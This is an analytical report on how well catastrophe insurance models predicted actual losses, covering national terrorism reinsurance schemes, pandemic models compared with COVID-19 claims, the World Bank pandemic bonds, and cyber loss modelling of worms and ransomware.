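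### Britain, France, Germany and Spain

Pool Re, the British scheme, is a mutual reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Members bear the first part of each loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest. The Treasury guarantees the pool if its money runs out. Unlike American insurers, Pool Re pays the government for its guarantee. CBO reported that this charge had recently risen from 10% to 50% of Pool Re's premiums.

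Pool Re has paid a little over £600 million in claims since 1993, before adjusting for inflation, mostly for the IRA bombs of the 1990s. It has built up a fund of more than £6 billion and has never called on its government guarantee. Its payouts average less than £20 million a year, but they were much higher in the 1990s, when one bomb could cost hundreds of millions, and have been much lower since. Pool Re has covered lost trade without property damage only since 2019, so its earlier payouts understate what knife and vehicle attacks would cost under today's terms.

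Since 1986, French law has required property insurers to cover terrorism. GAREAT, a pool that insurers set up after September 11, shares the losses on large properties among its members and buys private reinsurance. If a year's losses exceed a threshold of more than €2 billion, the state covers the rest without limit through its reinsurer, CCR. Losses have never come close to the threshold, even in 2015 and 2016, when the attacks in Paris and Nice killed many people but damaged little property.

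In Germany, terrorism cover for large properties is voluntary. Extremus, a specialist company that insurers founded in 2002, sells it to businesses with more than €25 million of insured property, so a small business hit by an attack like the one on the Berlin Christmas market would not have been a customer. Private reinsurers cover the first layer of losses, roughly €2 billion, and the government guarantees several billion euros above that. No claim has ever reached the government's layer.

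Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros has paid for terrorism more regularly than any other scheme. It is a public body, the oldest of the schemes, and covers floods, earthquakes and terrorism together. Policyholders fund it through a surcharge on their ordinary insurance, and it pays their claims directly, with no minimum total loss. Most of its claims are for floods, but it also paid for decades of attacks by ETA, including the 2006 bombing of the Madrid airport car park. Because it has no minimum, its accounts include the small and medium losses that terrorism often caused in Spain. The French state would probably have paid nothing for the same attacks in France, because the losses would have been below its threshold.

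### Australia's declared incidents

The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) began to cover terrorism in 2003. It collects premiums from insurers and buys private reinsurance, and it has a government guarantee of A$10 billion if those are not enough. CBO suggests that a government could buy private reinsurance for part of its cover to learn how the market prices the risk. But reinsurers rely partly on the commercial models, so their prices would not be an independent check on the models.

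The Australian scheme pays only after a minister declares an attack a terrorist incident. A declaration cancels the terrorism exclusions in commercial policies, whereas certification in the United States has the opposite effect. The first declaration followed the December 2014 siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney, in which a gunman held staff and customers hostage. Claims came to only a few million Australian dollars, which fell within the amounts insurers had agreed to bear themselves, so the pool paid nothing.

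On December 16, 2025, the Australian government declared the Bondi Beach shooting of December 14 a terrorist incident (ARPC, *Bondi Beach attack declared a terrorism incident*, 2025). Ministers said that no business should lose a legitimate claim because of a terrorism exclusion (Australian Treasury, *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims*, 2025). ARPC then asked insurers to report possible claims so it could estimate the loss and prepare for talks with its own reinsurers (Libatique, *ARPC requests Bondi terrorism claims notifications from insurers*). Most claims are probably for lost trade, because a shooting damages few buildings.

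A third declaration covered an attempted bombing of a crowd in Perth on January 26, 2026. ARPC's *Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026* (2026) reports no injuries or property damage and says that ARPC expects no insured losses. By contrast, the Las Vegas shooting in the United States caused $751 million in insured losses but was not certified as an act of terrorism.

### Payouts as a test of the models

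Before a scheme pays, an official must usually decide that the attack qualifies, and the loss must exceed the insurers' own share. Payouts therefore undercount attacks. The United States scheme has paid nothing since 2002, despite attacks there, and the Australian scheme paid nothing for the Lindt Café siege.

Payouts are slightly more informative about very large attacks. A government could not easily refuse to certify an attack that caused a $40 billion loss, and a loss of that size would probably exceed many insurers' deductibles. Zero payouts are therefore good evidence that no such attack has occurred, but this was already known from the news, so they add nothing to private insurers' loss record.

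The Federal Insurance Office used a commercial cyber model to estimate when an attack might trigger the American terrorism insurance programme. It simulated a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, using data from 61 insurers, and found that losses could reach the $200 million trigger at a return period between 50 and 100 years. This estimate assumes that the Treasury would certify the attack as an act of terrorism. If such a loss had a return period of 75 years and the Treasury certified only half of these attacks, the return period of a payment would be at least 150 years. No data exist for estimating the share that the Treasury would certify.

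## Pandemic models and the losses of COVID-19

Before 2020, insurers saw pandemics mainly as a threat to life insurance, because they kill people but leave buildings intact. Modelling firms built their pandemic models on that assumption. COVID-19 raised life insurance claims sharply, but in the first months most of the loss came from cancelled events, closed businesses and unpaid debts, which the models largely left out. Figures in this section are not adjusted for inflation unless stated otherwise.

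### From a pathogen to a life insurance claim

AIR Worldwide's *The AIR Pandemic Model*, a 2018 brochure, describes an event set of nearly one million outbreaks over 500,000 simulated years, or about two a year. The causes include influenza, cholera, plague, Ebola and coronaviruses, the family that includes the virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic. The model therefore allowed for a new coronavirus before COVID-19 appeared.

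For each outbreak, the model sets the starting place, how easily the pathogen spreads and how often it kills. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed (recovered or dead). Every simulated day it moves people from one group to the next, and it uses flight and commuting data to simulate how the infection spreads between places. The speed of the spread depends largely on the reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. At a reproduction number of 2, ten cases become about 10,000 after ten rounds of infection. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and travel restrictions slow the spread.

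The last steps convert infections into deaths by age and sex, and deaths into claims. *Pandemic Modelling* (2014), a set of Casualty Actuarial Society slides, calculates the claims from an American pandemic like that of 1957. The slides assume that all 22.1 million Americans aged 45 to 49 have life insurance, with an average benefit of $150,000. The pandemic kills an extra 0.42 per 1,000 people of that age but only 0.24 per 1,000 policyholders, who tend to be richer and healthier and to smoke less. That gives 5,309 deaths and $796 million in claims. Across all ages, 205,600 people die, including 82,600 policyholders, and claims total $6.9 billion. Insurers would already have set aside $0.9 billion of this as reserves, and reinsurers would pay $1.8 billion, leaving insurers with a loss of $4.2 billion before tax.

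The lower death rate for policyholders has a large effect on the result. It is based on the opinions of life insurance experts, whom the Society of Actuaries asked for estimates because nobody knew whether insurers' records from past pandemics still applied. According to the slides, the study used scenarios instead of a probabilistic model because only three influenza pandemics, SARS and the avian flu of the time were available for estimating severity.

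### What insurers expected before 2020

In January 2006, during an outbreak of avian flu, the Insurance Information Institute published estimates for the United States, which Insurance Journal reported. The table compares them with the scenarios in the slides and a later estimate by AIR.

| Projection | Scenario | Deaths in the United States | Extra life insurance claims ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
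| Insurance Information Institute, 2006 | Like 1957 or 1968 | Not given | 31 |
| Insurance Information Institute, 2006 | Like 1918 | 1.9 million | 133 |
| Casualty Actuarial Society slides, 2014 | Like 1957 | 209,000 | 2.8, after reserves, reinsurance and tax |
| Casualty Actuarial Society slides, 2014 | Like 1918 | 1.9 million | 64.3, on the same basis |
| AIR, 2018 | 1918 virus, modern medicine | Not given | 15.3–27.8 |

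The estimates for a repeat of 1918 differ almost ninefold. Part of the difference is accounting, since the slides deduct what insurers would recover or save in tax. Most of the rest probably comes from assumptions about medicine. AIR Worldwide's *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers* (2018) starts the outbreak in Kansas with a reproduction number of 1.8 to 2.48 and assumes that a vaccine arrives after six months. Antibiotics, antiviral drugs and intensive care reduce the share of patients who die by nearly 90%, while more air travel and an older population raise mortality by 30% and 8%. AIR concludes that the death rate would be nearly 70% lower than in 1918, with 21 to 33 million deaths worldwide. (Multiplying the three published factors gives a reduction of 86%, so the model must include other changes that the article does not list.)

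AIR's worldwide toll also depends on the 1918 death toll, which historical estimates put at anywhere from 20 million to 100 million. The middle of AIR's range, 27 million deaths in a population of 7.6 billion, is 3.6 per 1,000 people. That is 70% below a 1918 rate of about 12 per 1,000, or some 21 million deaths, which is near the bottom of the historical range. If 50 million people died in 1918, the same 70% reduction would give about 63 million deaths today. AIR warned that its scenario was not the worst case, since a new strain might resist the drugs or manufacturers might fail to produce a vaccine in time.

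Under Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, a life insurer must hold enough capital to survive 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people within a year, which the rules treat as a 1-in-200-year event. An insurer that would have to pay €10 billion more than its reserves if all its policyholders died therefore needs €15 million of capital for this risk. Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, cite an estimate more than three times as high, 4.8 deaths per 1,000 people, for the autumn 1918 influenza wave alone in Europe.

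Experts expected smaller pandemics much more often than once in 200 years. The slides count three or four influenza pandemics a century, and *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) reports that industry experts expected a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. In 2021 the hydrologist Marco Marani and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed curve to four centuries of epidemics and put the yearly chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at about 2%, or about once in 50 years. Although made after the event, their estimate is consistent with the view that such a pandemic was not extraordinary.

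### Deaths and life insurance claims, 2020–2021

The death counts below come from official American statistics. The death benefits come from the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, and include payments for ordinary deaths.

| Year | Deaths in the United States (million) | Extra deaths per 1,000 people, compared with 2019 | Life insurance death benefits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
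| 2019 | 2.85 | | 78 |
| 2020 | 3.38 | 1.6 | 90 |
| 2021 | 3.46 | 1.8 | 100 |

About 1.1 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in two years like 2019, although an ageing population would have caused a small part of that increase. This was more than five times the toll in the 1957-like scenario and a little over half the toll in the severe one. Worldwide, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths over the same two years, which is below AIR's range for a repeat of 1918.

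American life insurers did not benefit from that difference. Death benefits in the two years were $34 billion above the 2019 level, or about $26 billion above the level they would have reached had they kept growing by 3.4% a year, as they had since 2010. AIR had projected $15.3 billion to $27.8 billion for a virus as dangerous as that of 1918, probably because it expected fewer American deaths than COVID-19 caused. Influenza killed about 675,000 Americans in 1918–1919, when the population was about 103 million. If AIR's 70% reduction applied to the United States, a repeat of that pandemic in its model would have killed about 640,000 Americans, well below the actual toll of COVID-19. This was a size error caused by too much confidence in modern medicine.

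The European stress did better. It assumed extra claims of $1.50 for every $1,000 of cover, while the actual figure for the United States in 2021 was between $0.80 and $1.00, on roughly $21 trillion of life insurance. Extra deaths in the general population exceeded 1.5 per 1,000 in both 2020 and 2021, but insurers paid less because most of the dead were old, and old people tend to have small policies or none. Still, a pandemic that experts expected every 30 to 50 years used up more than half of a supposedly 1-in-200-year margin, and a virus that killed young adults as the 1918 strain did could easily have exceeded it.

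The age of the victims protected insurers less in 2021 than in 2020. After allowing for the same 3.4% growth, death benefits were about 12% above normal in 2020, when deaths were 19% above the 2019 level, and about 20% above normal in 2021, when deaths were 21% above it. Vaccines reached the elderly first, and the Delta variant killed many unvaccinated people of working age, whose policies are larger. The death rate of Americans aged 35 to 44 was about 45% higher in 2021 than in 2019, although drug overdoses account for part of the rise.

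Scott Davison, chief executive of the Indiana insurer OneAmerica, said at the end of 2021 that deaths among working-age people in its group policies had been 40% above the pre-pandemic level in the third quarter, and that a 10% rise would have been a 1-in-200-year event. That 10% is a very low threshold, which makes the 40% rise look almost impossible. If 3 in 1,000 working-age policyholders die in a normal year, a 10% rise adds 0.3 deaths per 1,000. The European stress adds 1.5 per 1,000, a 50% rise in the same group.

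### Losses from closed economies

Life insurance accounted for only 10% of the COVID-19 charges that insurers and reinsurers booked in the first half of 2020, and property and casualty insurance for the other 90%, according to Denis Kessler, chairman of the French reinsurer SCOR. He put the total at more than $20 billion. Intelligent Insurer's *Why the re/insurance industry failed to anticipate COVID-19’s P&C impact* (2020), which reports his speech, prints $20 million, but that must be a slip, because the 20 largest reinsurers alone reported about $12 billion of losses in those months, according to FAnews' *Covid-19* (2021).

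Kessler called this the biggest surprise of the crisis, since the industry had modelled the opposite. Most pandemic models estimated the number of victims and simplified the rest of the economy. Governments closed businesses and banned gatherings, which reduced deaths but caused other kinds of claims. Organisers claimed for cancelled events, and firms with the right policies claimed for lost trade. Insurers that guarantee companies' debts faced claims when the closures pushed firms into insolvency. In Kessler's words, political decisions "substituted life exposures with P&C exposures", where P&C means property and casualty.

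Richter and Wilson describe the pandemic stress tests that many insurers ran every year, with SARS as the mild case and the 1918 flu as the extreme one. Insurers usually concluded from these tests that falling financial markets would cost them far more than claims would. Risk managers named event cancellation, trade credit and business interruption without property damage as possible exceptions, but expected these losses to be small because few customers had the cover and the limits were low.

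The first part of that forecast was good. Analysts estimated that market movements in the first quarter of 2020 cut European insurers' solvency ratios, their capital as a share of what the rules require, by 16 to 25 percentage points, but the average ratio remained at 180% to 190%. The forecast for property and casualty claims failed in two ways. Event cancellation underwriters had assumed that a bad year would bring a few large losses, but in 2020 almost every event stopped at once. Wimbledon, which had cancellation cover, cancelled its 2020 tournament, while the French Open, which had none, moved to a later date. Insurers had also believed that most business interruption policies excluded pandemics or required property damage, and courts in several countries later had to decide whether they did.

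The models left out closures as a consequence of a pandemic, so the first failure was an error in the size of the loss, like the omission of the tsunami from the Japanese earthquake models. AIR's model included one kind of government action, travel restrictions, but only as a way to reduce infections and therefore claims. The second failure was an error about coverage.

Whether anyone could have modelled the closures is disputed. Jad Ariss, managing director of the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, writes in the foreword to Schanz and colleagues' report that such a government response is "neither predictable nor modellable". The evidence from SARS suggests otherwise. According to Richter and Wilson, SARS killed only 813 people, but the Asian Development Bank warned that it could cost East Asia $28 billion in output, about $35 million per death. So a modeller in 2019 had reason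 to expect that fear and restrictions could cause large losses even when few people died. Predicting what each government would close, and for how long, was much harder. But a modeller could still have described a scenario without giving it a probability, such as one in which every restaurant in ten countries closes for two months.

PathogenRX, a policy for business interruption caused by disease outbreaks, was on sale before the pandemic, but few companies bought it. An insurer must have some estimate of the risk to offer such cover, so weak demand is part of the reason pandemic models had little influence.

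### Forecasts of the total and the later count

Once the closures began, some analysts overestimated the insured loss. In May 2020 Lloyd's estimated the industry's underwriting losses for the year at $107 billion.

| Forecast, 2020 | Scope | Insured loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| WTW, optimistic case | United States and Britain | 11 |
| WTW, moderate case | United States and Britain | 38 |
| WTW, severe case | United States and Britain | 80 |
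| WTW, worst case | United States and Britain | 140 |
| Autonomous, a research firm | Worldwide, excluding life | 31–86 |
| Swiss Re, midpoint of public estimates | Worldwide, all lines | 55 |

By the following year, Aon's *COVID-19 losses per geography and risk class* gave a best estimate of $40 billion to $60 billion, though the broker noted that some insurers still expected nearly $100 billion and that litigation might delay the final figure for five years. In January 2022 the broker Howden counted $44 billion of insured losses so far, the third-largest total for any catastrophe, after Hurricane Katrina and the September 11 attacks. Cohn reported for Reuters that Howden called the projections above $100 billion "improbable". David Flandro, its head of analytics, said that insurers had sold only a limited amount of event cancellation and closure cover, and that claims of $40 billion had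 nearly exhausted it. Insurers had since excluded COVID-19 from many policies.

Flandro doesn't mention life insurance in explaining the $44 billion, so the figure apparently leaves out most death claims. Adding the $26 billion to $34 billion in extra American death benefits gives a total of at least $70 billion, and life insurers in other countries also paid more. Kessler's 90%–10% split was therefore true of the first half of 2020 but misleading about the pandemic as a whole.

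The $44 billion is within Autonomous's range and close to WTW's moderate case, although WTW covered only two countries. The early forecasts near the middle of the range were reasonable. The highest ones assumed that courts or legislators would make insurers pay for closures that their policies did not cover. Eight American states had introduced bills to require this, so the assumption had some basis, but it overstated insurers' losses. Before 2020, insurers had made the opposite mistake of expecting to pay almost nothing for closures.

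Even $107 billion would have been a small part of the economic loss. Schanz and colleagues put the lost output of 2020 at $4.5 trillion and insured business interruption losses at $20 billion to $40 billion, less than 1% of that output. Insurers worldwide collect about $30 billion a year in business interruption premiums, so they would have needed 150 years of premiums to cover all the lost output. Lost output overstates what businesses lost, because governments replaced much of their income. Insurers pay a larger share of natural disaster losses, about 38% by Verisk's estimate.

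### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

For one set of contracts, the probability of a pandemic was published before the pandemic happened. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the WHO estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month but $71 million three months later. To make money available sooner, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016. In July 2017 it bought $425 million of cover for the facility, $320 million through bonds and $105 million through swaps with insurance companies. Investors in the bonds received high interest, financed by donor governments, and lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. AIR calculated the probabilities and decided whether an outbreak met the conditions.

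The table combines figures from World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of catastrophe bonds.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, Lassa fever, two others |
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Modelled probability of a payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
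| Interest above the bank lending rate | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% | 100% |

Artemis does not state whether the probabilities are for one year or for the bonds' three-year term. If they are yearly, as is normal in the market, Class B had a return period of about 11 years and a 26% chance of paying out within three years. If they cover the whole term, the return period was about 31 years. One payout in three years would not be very surprising in either case, so it is only weak evidence about AIR's frequencies.

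For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. By then, the virus had to have killed 250 people in countries that borrow from the World Bank, with 20 deaths in each of at least two countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than a fifth of all reported cases. Cases in the borrowing countries also had to be growing exponentially, according to a formula that AIR applied to WHO data. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people but did not meet similar conditions, because too few people died in neighbouring countries. The facility paid $61.4 million towards two Congolese outbreaks from a separate donor fund.

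The COVID-19 outbreak officially started on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24, 2020. AIR needed two more weeks of data to measure growth, and on April 9 it ruled that the growth condition was not met. According to Gulf Times, the virus had by then killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. Artemis suggests that falling cases in China, which was included because it borrows from the World Bank, probably concealed the growth elsewhere. AIR's second report, dated April 16, found that the condition had been met since March 31.

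The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, and came from 16.67% of Class A and all of Class B. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* records that $63.34 million arrived on April 24 and $132.51 million on May 15. The bank divided the money among 64 of the poorest countries, in amounts of $1 million to $15 million, and had transferred all of it by the end of September. Those countries and others in the same group had reported 4,653 cases at the trigger date, which the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) presents as early in their outbreak. By April 24 they had reported 35,195, more than seven times as many.

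Speed had been the main selling point of the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, said in 2017 that money would "go right out" with the first case of Ebola. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, said in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) that the triggers had to be late and complicated to keep the probability of a payout low. Paying quickly conflicted with keeping payouts unlikely, because an outbreak is cheapest to stop before anyone can tell whether it will become a pandemic, and investors would have demanded much more interest to cover every small outbreak.

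The cost drew as much criticism as the delay. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums. If the modelled losses were yearly, the expected payout over three years was about $64 million, and the donors paid 1.7 times that. If the losses were for the whole term, they paid five times the expected payout. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the bonds to insuring a toaster. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* argues that the bank did not need the cover at such a price, because its lending normally changes by more than $430 million from one year to the next.

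The donors received more than they had paid, but the Center for Global Development points out that this does not make the bonds a good purchase, just as a winning lottery ticket can still have been a bad one. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re, which helped design the bonds, replied to critics that premiums reflect risk and were reasonable for a new product. Kim said the facility had raised as much as it could at the time. The Center for Global Development still defends the principle of paying out when a measurement reaches a set trigger. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced its payout within hours, because instruments had measured the earthquake as it happened. No instrument measures an epidemic that quickly, and countries with few laboratories report their cases and deaths late.

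The World Bank did not renew its pandemic bonds when they matured in July 2020. A spokesperson said there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", referring to the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

### Changes since 2020

Insurers excluded COVID-19 and similar diseases from many policies faster than modellers changed their models. These exclusions make future property and casualty losses smaller and easier to predict but leave businesses uninsured. Insurers' trade associations asked governments to carry the risk of closures. One American bill would have copied the terrorism backstop, with the federal government paying up to $750 billion a year. Richter and Wilson warn that under this design a government may keep businesses closed for longer, because insurers bear part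 of the cost.

Kessler called on reinsurers to study how governments had behaved and include that behavior in their models' estimates. Menzinger, who leads Swiss Re's work with governments, and Kraut both told Alloway that the risk models built for the World Bank bonds could be reused for later contracts. Those models would help with the frequency and spread of disease, but they did not cover lost trade.

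Richter and Wilson recommend reverse stress tests, which start from a ruinous loss and work back to its cause. An event cancellation underwriter would ask what could make nearly every policy pay its full limit at the same time. Answering this takes no probability estimates or epidemiology, and in 2019 a ban on public gatherings would have been an obvious answer. They also advise insurers to consider whether the lessons about policy wording apply to cyber insurance, where one event can affect many policyholders.

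## Cyber loss scenarios, worms and ransomware

One software flaw or one failed supplier can cause losses at thousands of insured companies on the same day. Insurers and modellers have published estimates of such a loss since at least 2015, but no cyber event has yet cost insurers nearly as much as those estimates. Actual losses came mainly from two worms in 2017 and a wave of separate ransomware attacks between 2019 and 2021. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Figures in this section are not adjusted for inflation unless stated otherwise.

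### Projections since 2015

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and University of Kent researcher who used to run Property Claim Services, cites the Lloyd's figures below in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role* (2024) and *Rewriting History* (2026). The insured loss figures come from Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) and Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025). CyberCube and Cyence are cyber modelling firms.

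| Year | Publisher | What the figure covers | Loss ($ billion) | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Lloyd's | Attack that blacks out the north-eastern United States | 243 to over 1,000, economic | None (scenario) |
| 2017 | Lloyd's and Cyence | Extreme outage at a cloud provider | 53 on average, economic | None (scenario) |
| 2017 | Lloyd's and Cyence | Attack through a widespread software flaw | 9.7–28.7, economic | None (scenario) |
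| 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | American cyber policies | 14.6, insured | 100 years |
| 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | American cyber policies | 16.1, insured | 200 years |
| 2023 | Guy Carpenter | Cyber policies worldwide, three models | 15.6–33.4, insured | 200 years |
| 2023 | Lloyd's | Attack on the financial system, cost over five years | 3,500, economic | None (scenario) |
| 2025 | Guy Carpenter | Cyber policies worldwide, three models | 20.1–45.6, insured | 200 years |

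Experience can in principle contradict Guy Carpenter's return periods, but quiet years are no evidence against the Lloyd's scenarios.

For the 2019 study, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube built a synthetic portfolio of $2.6 billion, apparently in premiums, to represent American cyber policies, and ran 23 kinds of disaster through it. The 1-in-200-year loss was only 10% larger than the 1-in-100-year loss, probably because policy limits cap the cost once an event reaches most customers. The costliest scenario, in which a leading operating system provider causes widespread data loss, produced a loss of $23.8 billion. This exceeds the 1-in-200-year loss, so the scenario's modeled frequency is less than once in 200 years.

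In the same study, a long outage at a leading cloud provider would cost American insurers $14.3 billion. According to Johansmeyer, Lloyd's expected insurance to cover 7% to 13% of the losses in its 2017 scenarios, which implies $3.7 billion to $6.9 billion worldwide for the $53 billion outage. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube cite a forecast that the cyber insurance market would more than double between 2017 and 2020, but that growth explains only part of the gap between the two estimates.

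### Why the vendors' models disagree

Guy Carpenter ran the same policies through models from CyberCube, Cyence and Moody's for its 2025 report. The table gives their estimates of worldwide insured losses in billions of dollars.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Cyence | 9.3 | 24.1 |
| Moody's | 6.7 | 20.1 |

CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is larger than the 1-in-200-year loss from either Cyence or Moody's. An insurer using CyberCube would therefore expect a $25 billion loss at least four times as often as one using either of the other models. Stephen Clark of Guidewire, which owns Cyence, writes in the report that each year without a major cyber event "tells us something too". Such years are weak evidence, though, because even ten of them would be only 1.16 times as likely with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 as with CyberCube's 1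 in 50.

Guy Carpenter attributes the disagreement mainly to the "footprint", the share of companies that one event reaches, and partly to frequency. The models' estimates are closest for data theft, for which past cases exist, and furthest apart for cloud outages. CyberCube's model puts the cost of cloud outages close to that of the worst ransomware attacks, while Moody's puts it much lower. Guy Carpenter says that all the models rely heavily on expert opinion because there are so few large claims to learn from, and that they are "untested" against a large catastrophe.

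Different models may also draw on the same experts. TechIntelPro's *CyberCube and Munich Re 2025 Systemic Cyber Risks Report Summary* (2025) describes a survey of 93 cybersecurity professionals that informed both CyberCube's model and Munich Re's, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that either is accurate.

Models with similar worldwide totals can also differ on regional losses. The losses projected by Cyence and Moody's differ by only 20% worldwide at the 1-in-200 point, but for Asia and the Pacific Moody's projects $5.1 billion and Cyence $2.3 billion.

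Missing data about the insured companies adds to the uncertainty. Guy Carpenter's database covers policies with $6.2 billion of premiums, which the firm scaled up to a market of $16.6 billion. ICMIF, a federation of co-operative and mutual insurers, published a comparison of the three models in which company revenue was the largest source of divergence in average losses and an even larger one in the rarest losses. Lost income depends on revenue, so an error in revenue causes an error in the modelled claim. For example, if an insurer records only that a firm earns between $10 million and $50 million a year, the model might use the midpoint of $30 million. If the firm earns $12 million, its modelled lost income would be two and a half times the correct amount. Coalition, a cyber insurer, similarly warned that proxies such as revenue bands could distort or inflate the simulated losses in Guy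 Carpenter's 2023 estimate.

*2025 Cyber Market Unveiled*, a report by the model vendor Guidewire, says the industry "simply does not fully trust ANY particular cyber model". The 1-in-200-year range rose by about a third between the 2023 and 2025 reports, although no catastrophe prompted the increase. Guy Carpenter says larger companies were buying more cover and the vendors had updated their models.

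### WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest precedents for the modelled events are two worms that spread through the same flaw in Microsoft Windows. WannaCry began on May 12, 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, and encrypted files on computers whose owners had not installed it. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

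NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers, whom the American government identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Once inside a company's network, it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, so a single unprotected computer could expose the whole company. It displayed a ransom demand but destroyed the data whether or not the victim paid. The worm reached at least 65 countries. Nuance, an American software company, put its loss at $90 million.

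The usual estimate of the economic loss from WannaCry, $4 billion, comes from Cyence. CBS News reported it only four days after the outbreak, as an amount that losses "could reach". The standard figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, from the White House. Researchers at RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, but Johansmeyer excludes both ends as outliers.

Lloyd's published its 2017 scenarios a few weeks after NotPetya, so they were not forecasts of it. NotPetya's economic loss of $10 billion is close to the $9.7 billion at the bottom of Lloyd's range for an attack through a widespread software flaw, which suggests that the lower figure was realistic. The scenario's insured share was less realistic. Property Claim Services put NotPetya's insured loss at more than $3 billion, about 30% of the economic loss, because most of the claims fell on policies that insurers had not written for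 cyber attacks. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube left this "silent" exposure out of their 2019 study, so a repeat of NotPetya would have cost insurers more than they projected.

A researcher found WannaCry's kill switch partly by luck, and luck also played a part in the failure of terrorist bombs after 2001. The actual loss is therefore a poor guide to what the worm could have cost.

### Johansmeyer's list of 24 cyber catastrophes

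Johansmeyer searched for public estimates of the economic loss from every cyber event since 1998 that had many victims and a loss of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He found 93 estimates from 20 sources, covering 24 events. If an event had only one estimate, he used it. When several estimates were close together, he used the average or the estimate from the most credible source, and when they diverged, he relied on his own judgement. He then adjusted the amounts for inflation at 3% a year.

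| Period | Events | Total economic loss (2025 $ billion) | Average per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2008 | 17 | 332 | 19.5 |
| 2009–2025 | 7 | 24 | 3.5 |

About 93% of the loss therefore predates 2009. The two costliest events were email worms, SoBig in 2003 ($73 billion) and MyDoom in 2004 ($72.8 billion). NotPetya, the largest event since 2009, cost $13 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have become much less severe and that economies can absorb them.

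He acknowledges that many of his sources are popular articles ranking the worst computer viruses, and that they may all repeat one original estimate. For the 1998 Chernobyl virus, the only source gives a range from $250 million to "several billions", and he chose $1 billion. He calls this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

The figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of the total, depend on mi2g, a British security firm. Critics accused mi2g of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer suggests this criticism may be the best sign of mi2g's credibility, which is a weak reason to trust a firm whose methods nobody can inspect. His tables are also inconsistent, because the final estimates add up to about $356 billion but the totals for his four categories of event add up to $378 billion.

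Johansmeyer argues that if the sources exaggerated, the true losses were smaller, which would strengthen his case. This holds for the overall size of cyber losses but not for the decline in the average cost per event. If the estimates for 1998–2008 were ten times too high, the average event then would have cost about $2 billion, less than the average since.

He also chose estimates differently for old and new events. For Klez, SoBig and ILOVEYOU he used the higher of two groups of estimates. For MOVEit, a 2023 theft of data through a widely used file transfer program, he chose $1 billion over published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. He had good reasons for the lower figure. The higher estimates come from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165. That method would give Wilton Re, a small reinsurer, a loss of $198 million, nearly 80% of its yearly premiums. Insurers also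 told him that the economic loss was below $1 billion. But he could not check the old estimates this way, and doing so might have reduced them too.

Johansmeyer's definition excludes attacks on a single company, however costly. Hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in September 2025, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), according to Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody’s RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. That is more than the cost of any event on Johansmeyer's list since NotPetya, and the stoppage affected suppliers with more than 100,000 workers.

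### The ransomware claims of 2019–2021

Ransomware caused cyber insurers' worst results to date, without any catastrophe. The loss ratio for American cyber policies, which is the share of premiums paid out in claims, rose from under half in 2019 to about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021, according to insurers' filings with state regulators.

A catastrophe model would miss a rise in separate attacks. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a premium of $10,000, and expects two claims a year per 100 policies at $225,000 each. That is 200 claims costing $45 million, or 45% of premiums. If criminals become more active and claims rise to three per 100 policies, the insurer pays $67.5 million, or 67.5% of premiums. A catastrophe model simulates failures that affect many companies through a shared weakness, so if each of the extra 100 attacks was separate, its simulated events include none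 of them. Guy Carpenter's loss curves also deliberately exclude such attacks, because the firm ran only the parts of the models that simulate shared failures.

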